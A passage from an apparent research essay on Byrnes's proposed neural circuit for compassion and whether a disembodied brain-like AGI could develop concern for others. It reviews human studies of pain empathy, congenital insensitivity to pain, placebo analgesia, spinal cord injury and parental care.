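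Calling this process empathy would be misleading. Byrnes calls it a transient empathetic simulation and says even this name may be too strong, since it requires only a learned association between Zoe and a feeling. It is quick, involuntary and not necessarily kind. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he suggests that envy and schadenfreude involve it too.

The last part turns the signal into compassion or spite, and it is the one Byrnes is least sure of. He describes it as "oversimplified at best". The circuit combines the flag with the output of the pleasure-and-displeasure predictor, which gives an estimate of how Zoe seems to be feeling. It then applies a setting that ranges from friend to enemy. If Zoe is a friend, her displeasure is unpleasant for Ben, and if she is an enemy, it is pleasant. Ben's arousal scales the effect up or down, according to how important she seems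 to him. Byrnes draws this as a diagram, and a simplified version in arithmetic would be:

reward = F × A × P

P is how pleased or displeased Zoe seems, F is the friend-or-enemy setting, and A is Ben's arousal. If P is −0.8 after the accident, F is 0.5 and A is 1, Ben's reward is their product, −0.4, so he wants her pain to stop. If he hated her, with F at −0.5, the reward would be +0.4 and he would enjoy the news. If she were a stranger who barely caught his attention, with A at 0.1, his reward would be −0.04 and he would soon forget about it.

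### What Byrnes has changed since 2024

*Social drives 1*, his November 2025 essay, describes the same circuit but now sorts its output into four kinds of reward, depending on the friend-or-enemy setting and on whether the other person is thinking about Ben at the time.

| | Ben sees Zoe as a friend | Ben sees Zoe as an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Zoe is not thinking about Ben | Sympathy Reward: he wants her to be happy | Schadenfreude Reward: he wants her to suffer |
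| Zoe is thinking about Ben | Approval Reward: he wants her to like him | Provocation Reward: he wants to pick a fight |

The same circuit also makes people want approval, because others are often looking at or speaking to them when it is most active. If Zoe turns to Ben and smiles, his brain learns that it is good for Zoe to be pleased with him. According to the essay, Ben still feels concern when he gets the message on the sofa, with no face or voice present, because the predictors can activate the innate circuit themselves. The message therefore produces real reward or penalty, without which a learned value would fade.

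Sympathy Reward also gives Ben a reason to leave the message unread, since that would spare him the bad feeling. Byrnes notes that Ben could also avoid it by, for example, deciding that Zoe is exaggerating or finding a reason to be angry with her. He thinks people often help anyway because they like to be seen as kind, and because anxiety keeps drawing their attention back to the other person's distress. So compassion in this theory is weaker than the formula suggests and partly depends on other drives.

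Byrnes's May 2026 preprint version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* lists the same components in its abstract: visual detectors in the midbrain, supervised learning in the amygdala, and brainstem control of attention and learning rates. Nothing in the abstract suggests he has changed the circuit.

There is still little evidence for the full circuit. Byrnes cites a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues in which rats freed trapped companions, but only ones they were on friendly terms with. This looks like the friend setting, but he admits that a simpler reflex could explain it, such as rats finding another rat's happy squeak rewarding. Commenting on *Social drives 1*, one reader asked why people feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier. Byrnes replied that the setting can flip within a second or two as a person attends to different things about someone. The same reader proposed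 some experiments on facial muscles and guilt, but Byrnes doubted that they were worth running because he could easily explain any result. He has a point that facial expressions correspond only loosely to circuits. But if one can explain any reaction by supposing that the friend setting flipped, everyday behaviour is only weak evidence for the circuit.

### Taking the body away

Suppose engineers copied this circuit into a brain-like AGI in a data centre. The AGI receives Zoe's message, and it has cameras and a microphone but no body.

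The detectors for other people would mostly still work without a body, because cameras can capture faces and microphones can capture voices. A text-only system would need something else to set off the flag, perhaps a rule that responds to messages from people. Engineers can write such rules, so the loss is small.

The predictors would be affected much more. A predictor learns from the difference between its output and a training label, which records what actually happened. Ben's pain predictor had labels from every stubbed toe and burned tongue of his childhood. In the machine, the pain label would always be zero. A predictor that always output zero would never make an error, so training would not push it towards any other output. It would output zero even when Zoe's hand was in the door. The same goes for nausea, cold, breathlessness and a racing heart. Byrnes classes pain and temperature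 as interoception, because the skin is an organ and the nerves involved belong to the system that monitors the body's condition, so a machine with no interoception in his sense has no pain either.

The machine might still learn a great deal about pain from text and video. It could work out that Zoe's fingers hurt and how long the pain would last. But this knowledge would be in the learned part of the system, unconnected to any signal that its innate circuits could respond to.

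Withdrawing attention from the body would also have no effect, because the machine would have no bodily input to ignore. When Ben's models of feeling come to represent Zoe's state, they draw on his years of aches and heartbeats. The machine has no such models for this step to activate.

The friend-or-enemy setting would still work in a machine, though it might not sort people the way Ben's does. Byrnes suggests that someone moves towards "friend" when thoughts of them coincide with positive valence, for example because they gave you food when you were hungry. A machine's friends would be the people who raised its reward. If its reward were a bank balance, good customers would move towards "friend" and an auditor who froze the account would move towards "enemy". Because the circuit reverses the sign for enemies, the auditor's distress would then be rewarding. An engineer who copied the whole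 circuit could get spite as well as compassion, and might do better to fix the setting at "friend" for everyone.

A machine without a body would also need a replacement for arousal. In people, arousal reflects how much is at stake, and Byrnes thinks a cell group in the brainstem, the locus coeruleus, controls it. A machine could compute something similar from how much a person is likely to affect its reward. But it would then care about people in proportion to their power over it, and Zoe, who has none, would get very little sympathy.

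### Could valence do the job alone?

The last stage of the circuit uses pleasure and displeasure rather than pain itself. Byrnes describes these as closely related to valence, which every reward learner has. The machine therefore has a signal that varies as its reward is better or worse than usual, and a predictor could learn from that signal. So the machine might have a useful displeasure predictor even though its pain predictor would be useless.

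A brain-like AGI without a body would probably need to observe its own reward for its displeasure to ground concern for others. When a person is miserable, they can feel it, and their cortex builds a model of the feeling. A reinforcement learner uses reward to adjust itself, but its designers don't have to include the reward among its observations. Without that input, the AGI might never form a model of its own displeasure that could become active again when it thought about someone else. Engineers could add the input, which would give the AGI a form of interoception (sensing one's own internal state) with a single variable and no body.

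The machine might handle the two pieces of bad news in Zoe's message differently. It has presumably failed at things, and its reward went down when it did, so it has some experience like missing a concert after months of rehearsal, but none like having broken fingers.

This may matter less than it seems. In Byrnes's design, the displeasure predictor uses models of feelings and ignores the situations that caused them. If the machine concludes from Zoe's words that she feels terrible, the idea of feeling terrible could activate that predictor whether the cause was a door or a concert. The reward needs only the right sign and roughly the right size, since the machine can work out from general knowledge that Zoe needs ice and a doctor, and that it shouldn't joke about the cello.

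All of this depends on whether the machine would have one concept that covered both its own drops in reward and Zoe's misery. Ben had a lot of help forming his, because he and Zoe cry, tense up and grimace in the same ways, and adults told him what he was feeling when he was small. Byrnes expects people's ideas of "me being happy" and "Ahmed being happy" to keep overlapping even after the values people attach to those ideas no longer do, but he is talking about people. A machine might find the common pattern because that gives a simpler description of the world. It might equally class its own reward with processor load and disk space, as a fact about computers. I know of no experiment that settles this for anything like a brain-like AGI.

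If no shared concept formed, the predictor would have to rely on the kinds of situation in which the machine itself had lost reward. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes describes a socially inattentive person who makes a similar mistake by wanting others to have what he would like in their place. That person at least has a body much like everyone else's to guess from. A machine driven by curiosity would lose reward when nothing new was happening, so it might mistake Zoe's rest in a quiet room after surgery for suffering and try to help by keeping her awake with interesting facts. A machine driven by its bank balance might pity her for giving money to charity.

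The machine could also misjudge how bad someone's pain is. Ben's scale for displeasure includes the worst pain he has ever been in. If the machine's scale ran only from a good forecast to a bad one, it might rate a crushed hand as little worse than a misprint.

Some evidence suggests that valence can attach to another person's happiness without shared experience. USC Dornsife describes a study in *Psychological Science* in which people came to care more about someone whose joy the researchers had paired with rewards for the participants. The effect was subtle, and it lasted after the rewards stopped. One would hope for this kind of learning in a machine that had only valence. But the participants already had human social instincts, and in Byrnes's terms the rewards may simply have moved the person towards "friend". The study can't show that pairing would produce concern in a learner that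 started without those instincts.

### Do people use their own pain to read other people's?

If people don't rely on their own pain to register Zoe's, a machine without pain loses less than the previous argument suggests. Brain imaging at first seemed to show that they do. *Research progress on the mechanisms of pain empathy* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews a 2004 experiment in which Singer and colleagues scanned people while they or their spouses received painful stimulation. The anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, two regions that respond to the unpleasantness of pain, became active when people witnessed a spouse's pain. The somatosensory cortex, which registers where and how the body hurts, became active when the pain was their own. In 2019, other researchers found neurons in the rat's anterior cingulate that fired more when the animal saw another rat in pain.

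Many researchers took the overlap to mean that we understand other people's pain by running a version of our own. Another explanation is that the shared activity reflects salience, since feeling pain and seeing someone else in pain are both alarming and hard to ignore. Riečanský and Lamm (2019), in *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy*, note that activity in the brain's pain regions may track how intense or attention-grabbing a stimulus is, whether or not it hurts. They also describe a spinal reflex that pulls a limb away from a painful stimulus. The reflex gets stronger when people look at injuries, but other unpleasant pictures strengthen it too, so the effect is not specific to seeing injuries.

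Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, tested the overlap more strictly. They applied heat of 46, 47 or 48°C to the forearms and feet of 28 people in a scanner, and also showed these people pictures of injured hands and feet and asked them to imagine that the injuries were happening to them. Participants rated both kinds of pain as about equally intense. The researchers then measured how often each of two whole-brain activity patterns correctly identified the more painful of two conditions, where guessing would be right half the time. One pattern had been developed in earlier work to track a person's own pain, and the other was newly trained to track the pain in the pictures.

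| Pattern of brain activity | Correct for the person's own pain | Correct for pain in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the person's own pain | 100% | 32% |
| Tracks pain in the pictures | 64% | 100% |

Neither 32 nor 64 per cent differed reliably from guessing. The insula and cingulate were active during both kinds of pain, as in earlier studies, but even within those regions the detailed pattern for one kind didn't predict the other. The pattern for pictured pain included areas that people use to think about others' thoughts and intentions. A smaller study of 15 people, using electric shocks and pictures of other people's pain, also found that brain patterns distinguished the two kinds of pain.

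This is strong evidence against the idea that seeing an injury replays one's own pain in the same neural code, but weaker evidence against any overlap between the two. Heat on the skin and a photograph differ in many ways besides whose pain is involved, and Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their method was not the most sensitive one for finding overlap. Training a single pattern on both kinds of pain at once would have been more sensitive.

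Li, Racey and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, suspected that averaging across a group had obscured a minority who do share other people's pain. As many as a quarter of people report feeling some pain when they see someone hurt. The researchers screened about 500 students with videos of injections and sports injuries, then scanned 65 of them, including 40 who reported such pain. Before each shock, an arrow showed whether the participant or the experimenter would receive it, and one, two or three lightning bolts showed its strength. The experimenter never received a shock, but most participants tended to believe that she had.

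A program trained on the participants' own pain could detect the experimenter's supposed pain at better than chance in three of the eight brain areas tested (the cingulate on both sides and the right insula). In people who reported feeling others' pain, it was also harder to tell from brain activity whose turn it was. So the brain's responses to one's own pain and to others' pain seem to overlap somewhat, and more in some people. But a program trained on the experimenter's pain couldn't detect that same pain in any of the eight areas, though it could detect the participants' own. The same lightning bolts also announced both kinds of shock, so the first program may have been partly detecting a reaction to an alarming symbol.

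Experiments that change a person's response to one kind of pain, their own or someone else's, and measure the effect on the other are more informative than scans alone. Krishnan and colleagues cite evidence that placebos that dull people's own pain also reduce their response to someone else's, and Li and colleagues cite evidence that drugs that block the brain's opioids affect neural responses to both. These findings support the idea of a common process, which could be the unpleasantness of pain or a more general unpleasantness. Riečanský and Lamm want more such tests, and preliminary results from their own group suggest that the somatosensory part of the response isn't specific to sharing pain.

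Byrnes's proposal is compatible with Krishnan's results. It needs only a fraction-of-a-second link between an idea of Zoe's feeling and a signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem, and Ben doesn't have to feel anything in his own hand. A scan that adds up activity over several seconds could easily miss that. The proposal also predicts that a predictor trained on Ben's own displeasure responds to Zoe's. The imaging is slight evidence against this, because the pattern for pictured pain had almost no correlation with a pattern for general negative emotion. But it is a weak test, since a predictor made of a few small groups of cells might not show up in a whole-brain pattern.

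If the rival view is right and people mostly infer Zoe's pain from what they have learned about hands, doors and Zoe, a system without a body could learn to infer it too. Salience could make the system attend to her. But neither inference nor attention would make it want her pain to stop, as Byrnes's torturer example shows. It would still need some link from the inference to reward, and the scans don't show whether a person's own pain has to help build that link. Studies of people born unable to feel pain come closer to answering that.

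## What people with altered pain and body signals show

Congenital insensitivity to pain is a rare genetic condition that leaves people unable to feel pain, and often heat or cold, from birth. *A Systematic Review of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain, a Rare Disease* cites an estimate of 1 person in 25,000, though the exact figure is unknown. In the best-described form, a faulty gene deprives sensory nerves of a growth signal they need to develop and survive. In another form, the nerves are present but lack a working sodium channel, so pain signals do not start, though touch is normal.

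A woman with this condition could rest her palm on the hot pan from the kitchen example and not notice until she saw the blister. In Byrnes's terms, her pain predictor, like the machine's, has been trained on a label that is always zero. She differs from the machine in nearly every other way. She gets hungry, frightened and lonely, and she grew up among people.

Hypnosis, a placebo or a drug can briefly dull pain in volunteers who have felt it all their lives. Studies of these volunteers can show whether concern for suffering depends on a working pain signal at the time, while studies of patients born without pain can show whether people need to have felt pain to learn that concern. Both findings would help in choosing between giving an AGI a body only for training and giving it one permanently.

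### People who have never felt pain

In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested how patients with congenital insensitivity to pain judge other people's pain. The patients rated verbal descriptions of painful situations much as other people did, and they were about as likely to see pain in a face. They differed when they watched video clips of events that would hurt, with no sight or sound of the victim's reaction. Their pain ratings for the clips were lower on average and varied more from person to person, and the clips upset them less.

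A patient who doesn't feel pain normally might know that shutting your fingers in a car door is agony, and recognize agony in another person's face, yet underrate the pain when she watches a silent film of a door closing on a hand. One possible reason is that a description names the event, and she has heard what people say about such events. With the film, she has to judge the pain from the speed of the door and the position of the fingers, which is easier for someone who has felt a lifetime of bumps and cuts.

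The patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy also gave higher ratings of other people's pain, whether they were judging faces or events. Danziger and colleagues found no such link in the comparison group. They concluded that people don't need normal experience of pain to empathize with it, but that people without that experience may greatly underestimate others' pain unless they are empathic enough to compensate.

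That reading is plausible, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it seems. If ordinary people mostly agree about how much a needle hurts, differences in personality can't explain much variation in their ratings. The patients disagreed more, at least about the clips, so a correlation could show up more easily among them. The correlation also doesn't show causation. An empathic patient may pay closer attention to injuries, or may simply give high ratings on any scale about feelings.

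In 2009 Danziger's team scanned 13 patients who cannot feel pain and 13 healthy people while they watched videos of injuries and of faces in pain. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex became active in both groups. Many researchers had thought these regions were replaying the viewer's own pain, but the patients had no pain of their own to replay. Danziger's team suggested that the activity reflects how emotionally unpleasant the scene is, since the same regions respond to grief and social exclusion. The patients may have been drawing on that kind of suffering to understand physical pain.

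However, stronger activity in the insula and mid-cingulate went with greater physical arousal in the healthy viewers but not in the patients. Among the patients only, those with higher empathy scores had more activity in midline brain areas that people use to take another person's perspective. *Walking a fine line* (Newton, 2013), a review about empathy in doctors, places this activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the cingulate. Both findings suggest that the patients relied more on thinking and less on their bodies to reach a similar reaction.

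The shared brain activity is weaker evidence of shared feeling than it first appears. In a small study quoted in Cocks's *hard to ignore*, researchers pressed on the skin of two people born without pain and four ordinary volunteers, hard enough to cause pain normally. The two people born without pain felt none, yet they showed normal activity across the regions often called the pain matrix. If those regions respond to anything striking, their activity in Danziger's patients may show only that injuries caught the patients' attention. According to Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain*, the neuroscientist Tor Wager was unimpressed by the small study. He thought the researchers should have increased the stimulus in steps and compared how brain activity changed in each group, because certain patterns within the network may still be specific to pain. His criticism is hard to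 dismiss, since the study included only six people.

The patients' emotional responses are better evidence that they care. *Pain suffering and the self* reports that images of bodily damage distress both people with congenital insensitivity to pain and people born without a particular limb. In the second group, the anterior insula also responds when they see that limb hurt in someone else. Higher-level thought, such as remembering what other people have gone through, may produce the distress. The missing-limb cases are less extreme than they sound, since these people have felt pain elsewhere in their bodies.

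Byrnes's circuit can explain the pattern fairly well. A miserable face would remind a patient of her own misery, and her displeasure predictor can respond to that, but an injury without any sign of distress mainly suggests a bodily feeling she has never had. However, the same results fit the rival view that people infer others' pain from general knowledge and then react to what that pain means.

These findings don't settle whether Millidge is right either. On his account, the patient's estimate for "my fingers are crushed" should carry over to Zoe's fingers. That estimate shouldn't be neutral, because a child who can't feel pain still learns from infections, hospital visits and frightened parents that injuries are bad. A weakened but still present reaction to other people's injuries is therefore about what his theory would predict for her.

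Some people show the reverse pattern. Scientific American describes prison inmates with high psychopathy scores whose brains responded normally when they imagined their own finger smashed in a drawer, but abnormally when they imagined someone else's.

### Dulling pain for an hour

Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017), in *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, scanned 20 healthy volunteers, once in their normal state and once after an anaesthetist had used hypnosis to make the right hand less sensitive to pain. They discarded three people's scans because of movement and noise. The volunteers first felt heat on the right hand, then looked at photographs of hands in surgical settings, some in painful situations and others in painless but unpleasant-looking ones. Their only task was to press a button whenever the picture showed a left hand, which did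 not require them to think about feelings.

Under hypnosis, the heat began to hurt at a temperature 1.3 degrees higher on average. In the normal state, the painful photographs activated the anterior insula, the amygdala and several other areas more than the painless ones did. Under hypnosis, that difference disappeared in the pain-related regions. The brain's responses to rare, unexpected pictures did not weaken, so it is unlikely that the volunteers were just drowsy or inattentive.

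This looks like good evidence that people use their own pain system to react to other people's pain, but hypnosis may have had a broader effect, such as encouraging the volunteers to turn their attention away from anything to do with pain. A shift of 1.3 degrees is a modest change in someone's own pain, yet the response to the photographs vanished. Braboszcz and colleagues mention other work in which hypnotic relaxation, without any suggestion of pain relief, lowered activity in part of the cingulate, but their own experiment did not test this. They also could not collect ratings inside the scanner, so nobody knows whether the volunteers minded the photographs less.

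They also suggest that Krishnan and colleagues found separate brain patterns for the two kinds of pain because participants had to imagine the injuries as their own, which encourages deliberate perspective-taking. Braboszcz and colleagues had participants sort left hands from right, which allows a more automatic reaction, and found overlapping patterns in the insula.

Placebos let researchers study something closer to ordinary pain relief. In 2015, Markus Rütgen and colleagues reported an experiment in which about 100 people took either a dummy pill they believed was a painkiller or nothing. The pill reduced their own pain from electric shocks. It also lowered their ratings of another person's pain and of how unpleasant it was to witness, and reduced activity in the mid-cingulate and left anterior insula. When the researchers then gave participants naltrexone, a drug that blocks the brain's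 opioid receptors, both the pain relief and the weaker response to another person's pain went away, so the two effects probably share a mechanism.

A later experiment from the same laboratory used touch to test whether believing they have taken a strong painkiller makes people calmer about everything. The placebo also made unpleasant touch less unpleasant, both when participants felt it and when they watched somebody else receive it, but it had no effect on pleasant touch. Naltrexone reversed only the effects on pain. So part of the placebo's effect seems specific to pain, and part seems to apply to unpleasant experience more widely.

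In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* (2021), Hartmann, Riva and colleagues from the same laboratory tested whether people share another person's pain separately for each hand. They registered their predictions before collecting data. A medical student posing as a doctor rubbed gel on both of a participant's hands and described the gel on the right hand as a powerful anaesthetic. The experimenters then gave both hands electric shocks and secretly turned down the ones to the right hand, so the gel seemed to work. They recruited 78 people and excluded 20 who didn't respond to the placebo and 13 for other reasons, which left 45.

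The gel worked well on the participants' own pain. On a scale from 0 to 8, they later gave shocks to the right hand an average rating of 3.64 and shocks to the left 5.26. They then looked at photographs of everyday accidents to people's right and left hands, and rated how painful each accident was for the person and how unpleasant the photograph was to look at. If people use their own right hand to understand an injury to someone else's, they should have rated the right-hand accidents lower.

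Participants' ratings showed no reduction in pain or unpleasantness for right hands compared with left hands. They rated accidents as more painful than harmless versions of the same scenes by 5.42 points for right hands and 5.38 for left hands. The differences in unpleasantness were 3.80 and 3.67 points. A Bayesian comparison, which weighs how well two hypotheses fit the data, favoured "no reduction" over "a reduction" by about 8 to 1 for pain and 14 to 1 for unpleasantness. The somatosensory cortex showed no effect either, and the anterior insula was, if anything, more active for pictures of right hands.

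This doesn't overturn the earlier placebo findings. Rütgen and colleagues dulled pain all over the body and found that this changed how unpleasant other people's pain was, but not the part of the response that registers where it hurts. Hartmann and colleagues found hints of the same general effect. Before their main experiment, 38 other people rated the photographs online with no placebo and found the accidents more unpleasant than the placebo group did (5.05 against 4.08). The two groups rated the victims' pain similarly, which may mean that the placebo group understood the pain just as well but minded it less.

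The comparison is shaky because the researchers planned it only after seeing their results. The online raters were older on average, saw almost twice as many scenes, and found even the harmless pictures slightly more unpleasant. The main experiment also had no group without a placebo, which a test of the general effect would need.

A real painkiller also reduced empathy in two double-blind experiments, with 80 and 114 participants, that Dominik Mischkowski and colleagues published in 2016. Students took either 1,000 milligrams of paracetamol or a placebo drink and read about other people's misfortunes. In the second experiment, they also imagined another participant hearing painfully loud blasts of noise. The students who took paracetamol found the noise less unpleasant themselves, which statistically accounted for some of the reduction in empathy. Hartmann and colleagues count these experiments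 as an independent replication of Rütgen's ratings.

Mischkowski's group later found that paracetamol also reduced students' pleasure at reading about other people's good fortune. Since the drug dulls responses to other people's happiness as well as their pain, it probably does more than switch off a shared pain circuit. It may weaken feelings about other people in general.

Together with the patient studies, these experiments suggest that people's current capacity to feel bad contributes to their concern for others, even after a lifetime of learning. This adds to the worry that an AGI's concern might weaken as soon as engineers disconnected its simulated body. But the effects in humans are small, and people on paracetamol still care when somebody is hurt. And an hour of pain relief can't show what would happen over years, when learned values would have time to fade too.

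### When the spinal cord is cut

Someone with a complete injury to the thoracic spinal cord, in the upper and middle back, loses all feeling below the injury, including touch and warmth. They still have normal feeling in their hands and face. Some signals from the heart and gut still reach the brain, because the vagus nerve bypasses the spinal cord. If concern for others depends on signals from one's own body, we might expect people with these injuries to have less of it.

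Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, compared 15 people with spinal cord injuries and 15 healthy people in Rome. Everyone filled in a standard four-part empathy questionnaire.

| Part of the questionnaire | Spinal cord injury | Healthy comparison group | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective taking: seeing another's point of view | 16.4 | 20.6 | Yes |
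| Empathic concern: sympathy and compassion | 16.7 | 20.4 | Yes |
| Fantasy: entering into imaginary situations | 13.9 | 17.5 | No |
| Personal distress: becoming anxious at others' misfortunes | 8.1 | 9.1 | No |

The injured people's lower score for empathic concern fits the idea that compassion needs a fully connected body, but it could also come from chronic pain, which all 15 of them had. In six of them the pain was neuropathic, meaning it came from damage to the nervous system itself. Those who had found their pain most unpleasant over an eight-month period tended to score lowest on empathic concern, with a correlation of about −0.6. Pain in the previous week showed no reliable link. Galli and colleagues conclude that long-lasting pain makes people less responsive to the pain of others.

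If they are right, the study is really about too much pain, not missing body signals. The level of the injury gives a rough way to separate the two explanations, because a higher injury cuts off more of the body. Injuries in this group ranged from the third thoracic vertebra, near the top of the back, to the twelfth, near the bottom of the ribs. If lost signals reduced concern, people with higher injuries should have scored lower, but Galli and colleagues found no significant correlation between scores and injury level. With 15 people, they could easily have missed a modest one.

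The evidence that pain is the cause isn't strong either. The researchers tested many correlations, and a few will look strong by chance. Low mood might also lead a person to rate the same pain as more unpleasant and to describe herself as less sympathetic. Galli and colleagues excluded anyone with a psychiatric disorder, which makes depression a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out milder unhappiness.

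Disability is a third possible cause. The injured group had been through a serious accident or illness, which would have cost many of them independence, work or friends, while the comparison group had not. Separating these causes would require testing people with the same injuries but no chronic pain, people with chronic pain but no injury, and people with a comparable disability but intact sensation.

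Galli and colleagues cite an earlier study by Guadagni and colleagues (2019) that found almost the opposite. The injured people scored higher than the comparison group on perspective taking and did not differ significantly on the other three parts of the questionnaire. Their injuries were in the neck but incomplete, so some signals still got past, and the researchers did not take chronic pain into account. Two small studies that found effects in opposite directions can't support much of a conclusion.

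The Rome researchers also timed people as they sorted pictures of a hand into painful, with a needle touching it, and painless, with a cotton bud touching it. The injured group took about 940 milliseconds to classify the needle pictures and the healthy group about 790, with no reliable difference for the cotton bud. Both groups were right about 96 per cent of the time, so they understood the pictures. Galli and colleagues interpreted the delay as a weaker urge to avoid the sight of someone else's pain, but it could equally mean that people who live with pain find it harder to ignore a needle.

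A few other cases suggest that concern for others may depend more on the body's general state of alarm than on pain. Newton mentions a study of people with primary autonomic failure, in which the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure and sweating stop working properly. They scored lower on emotional empathy than other people of the same age and sex. This fits the role of arousal in Byrnes's circuit, where a weak bodily reaction would make someone else's trouble seem less important. But the illness is serious and long-lasting, so it is again hard to tell what caused the difference.

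*How Do You Feel when You Can't Feel Your Body?* describes a man with depersonalisation disorder, a condition in which people feel detached from themselves and their bodies. He felt less sadness and discomfort than other people when watching scenes of deliberate violence, and he said he had trouble feeling compassion. A single case can't show whether detachment from his body weakened these feelings or whether one underlying problem caused both.

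### How far the cases carry over to a machine

Each of these groups lacked something that a disembodied AGI would also lack, but they still had much that the AGI would not.

| | Born without pain | Complete thoracic injury | Disembodied AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own pain | Little or none | Yes, often chronic | None |
| Touch | Usually normal | Only above the injury | None |
| Hunger and thirst | Yes | Yes | None |
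| Racing heart, tight stomach | Yes, though some forms damage the nerves involved | In part | None |
| Grief, fear, loneliness | Yes | Yes | Only if designers supply something similar |
| Childhood with carers | Yes | Yes | No, unless someone arranges it |
| Innate social circuits | Yes | Yes | Only if designers copy them |

Patients born without pain seem to have developed most of the usual concern for others, even though their pain predictors were as useless as those of a machine without a body would be. This supports the idea that, in a machine with social circuits, displeasure of some other kind could ground concern for people in pain. The support is only partial, because the patients' displeasure probably included grief and fear, which are richer than a drop in a reward signal.

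Suppose a machine helping on a hospital ward notices that a man who has had a stroke has his hand trapped against a bed rail. He can't speak and his face is still, so the scene is much like one of Danziger's silent clips. The machine could avoid the mistake Danziger's patients made in judging pain, because it could learn from thousands of medical records how much a trapped hand hurts. But the patients were also less upset by the clips, and more facts wouldn't necessarily change that. Patients who were empathic by temperament seem to have made up for their lack of pain, but a machine without social drives would have no way to do so.

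Giving the machine pain might not make it kinder. If Galli and colleagues are right about chronic pain, an agent that is often in pain may become less concerned about others, much as a hungry person loses interest in things other than food. A pain signal that helped a machine learn about suffering in training could later distract it from other people's suffering. The evidence for this in humans is thin, but it is a reason to test such a signal rather than assume it would help.

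The cases are also limited because most involve the loss of only one feeling or drive. Suppose pain, hunger, grief and fear can each teach a person what it is like to feel bad, and any one of them is enough. People who lack only pain would then still show concern, and people who lack only fear probably would too. Each would look dispensable, even though a learner with none of them might never develop concern.

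A better test would be a person who lacked several of these signals at once. *Congenital absence of touch does not preclude normal cognitive and socioemotional development* (Mason, Reder and colleagues, 2024) describes the nearest example, a woman referred to as Kim who has never been able to feel touch, temperature or pain on the surface of her body. She has above-average intelligence, recognises emotions in herself and others, and gets on normally with many kinds of people. She is anxious, but mostly about realistic dangers that come with not being able to feel her surroundings. She is only one person, and a normal social life isn't a direct measure of compassion, but her case makes it harder to argue that Danziger's patients could care about other people's pain only because they could feel touch.

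## Touch, attachment and the need for company

Ben could draw on his own aches and bruises when he heard about Zoe's broken fingers. A father woken at night by his three-week-old daughter has much less to draw on. He can't remember being that young and doesn't know whether she is hungry, cold or in pain, but her crying gets him out of bed within seconds. Some researchers think that compassion began with responses like his, and that concern for strangers is an extension of concern for helpless young.

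### Compassion as an extension of parental care

*The Neurobiology and Development of Human Morality in Light of Evolution* recounts Darwin's proposal that the moral sense first arose from parental and social instincts. The philosopher Patricia Churchland has developed a version of this idea based on modern neuroscience. Any animal needs circuits that make cold, hunger and danger feel bad, so that it looks after itself. Newborn mammals are helpless and live on their mother's milk, so a mother that looked after only herself would leave no descendants. In Churchland's account, evolution adapted the self-care circuits so that a threat to a mother's young troubles her much as a threat to herself would. In highly social species, this concern then spread to mates, kin and other members of the group. She thinks human ethics combines this caring with an understanding of other minds, practical problem-solving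 and the learning of local customs, and that explicit rules come later, if at all.

Chang, Brent and colleagues (2014), in *Neuroethology of Primate Social Behavior*, argue that social behaviour often evolved by reusing mechanisms that had another purpose. One example is the hormone oxytocin, which seems to have reduced anxiety in early vertebrates and made them more tolerant of each other. Mammals may have co-opted it for parenting and bonding. *Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior* describes experiments in which a nasal spray of oxytocin strengthened adults' preference for infants' faces and made women more responsive to crying. Some well-known effects of these sprays, particularly on trust, have failed to replicate, so the spray experiments are weaker evidence than the animal work.

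The psychologist Stephanie Preston proposes, more specifically, that people who run into a burning building or jump into icy water for a stranger are using the same brain system that rats use to care for pups. A female rat that has never had pups tends to avoid them at first, but giving birth or spending time around pups changes this, and even males can come to approach pups and carry them to safety. According to *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations*, the circuits involved overlap with the brain's general reward system, and a part of the hypothalamus called the medial preoptic area is critical for retrieving the young. A stranger in an emergency is like a baby who has crawled too near the stairs, because the victim is helpless and in distress and the rescuer, like the baby's parent, can help immediately. The human evidence is thin so far. *Altruistic responses to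 the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes*, a 2023 study, calls its support for the idea "preliminary".

Byrnes would agree with much of this. Both accounts trace caring to innate circuits that supply reward, and rely on learning to extend it to new people and situations. But in Byrnes's circuit, Ben's response to Zoe depends on a predictor trained on his own bad feelings, whereas in the parental account a baby's cry can trigger the father's response directly, without any memory of a similar feeling. This makes the symbol grounding problem easier at first, because an innate circuit can recognise the sound of a cry.

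The parental account also fits Danziger's patients, who underrated injuries mainly in film clips that showed no reaction from the victim and so contained no cue that a parent would respond to. Byrnes's circuit can explain this too, so the finding doesn't help decide between the two accounts.

Zoe's text message is harder for the parental account to explain, because Zoe is an adult and the message contains no cry. Ben would have to learn that such a message resembles a cry for help, and by Byrnes's tofu argument, that learned resemblance should fade if nothing innate ever confirms it. Perhaps friends in trouble weep and grimace often enough to maintain it. Even so, parental care would explain compassion for a lost toddler better than compassion for a bankrupt uncle, and people do seem to find the toddler easier to pity.

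Parental care is also selective. A ewe that nurses her own lamb butts away a strange one, and human parents spend money on their own children's birthdays that could have fed other children. A system built on this instinct might care intensely about a few people and very little about everyone else.

### Two artificial mothers

In the 1950s, most psychologists explained the bond between parent and infant without appealing to any such instinct. They thought the infant learned to love its mother because she relieved its hunger, thirst and pain. On this view, she became attractive in the same way as the student's bakery, because good things happened when she was there.

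Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, came to doubt that infants become attached to their mothers because their mothers feed them. He had raised more than 60 rhesus monkeys by bottle after his team took them from their mothers within 12 hours of birth. The infants became strongly attached to the gauze nappies that covered the cage floor, although nobody had ever fed them from a nappy. They had tantrums when someone took the nappies away to wash them.

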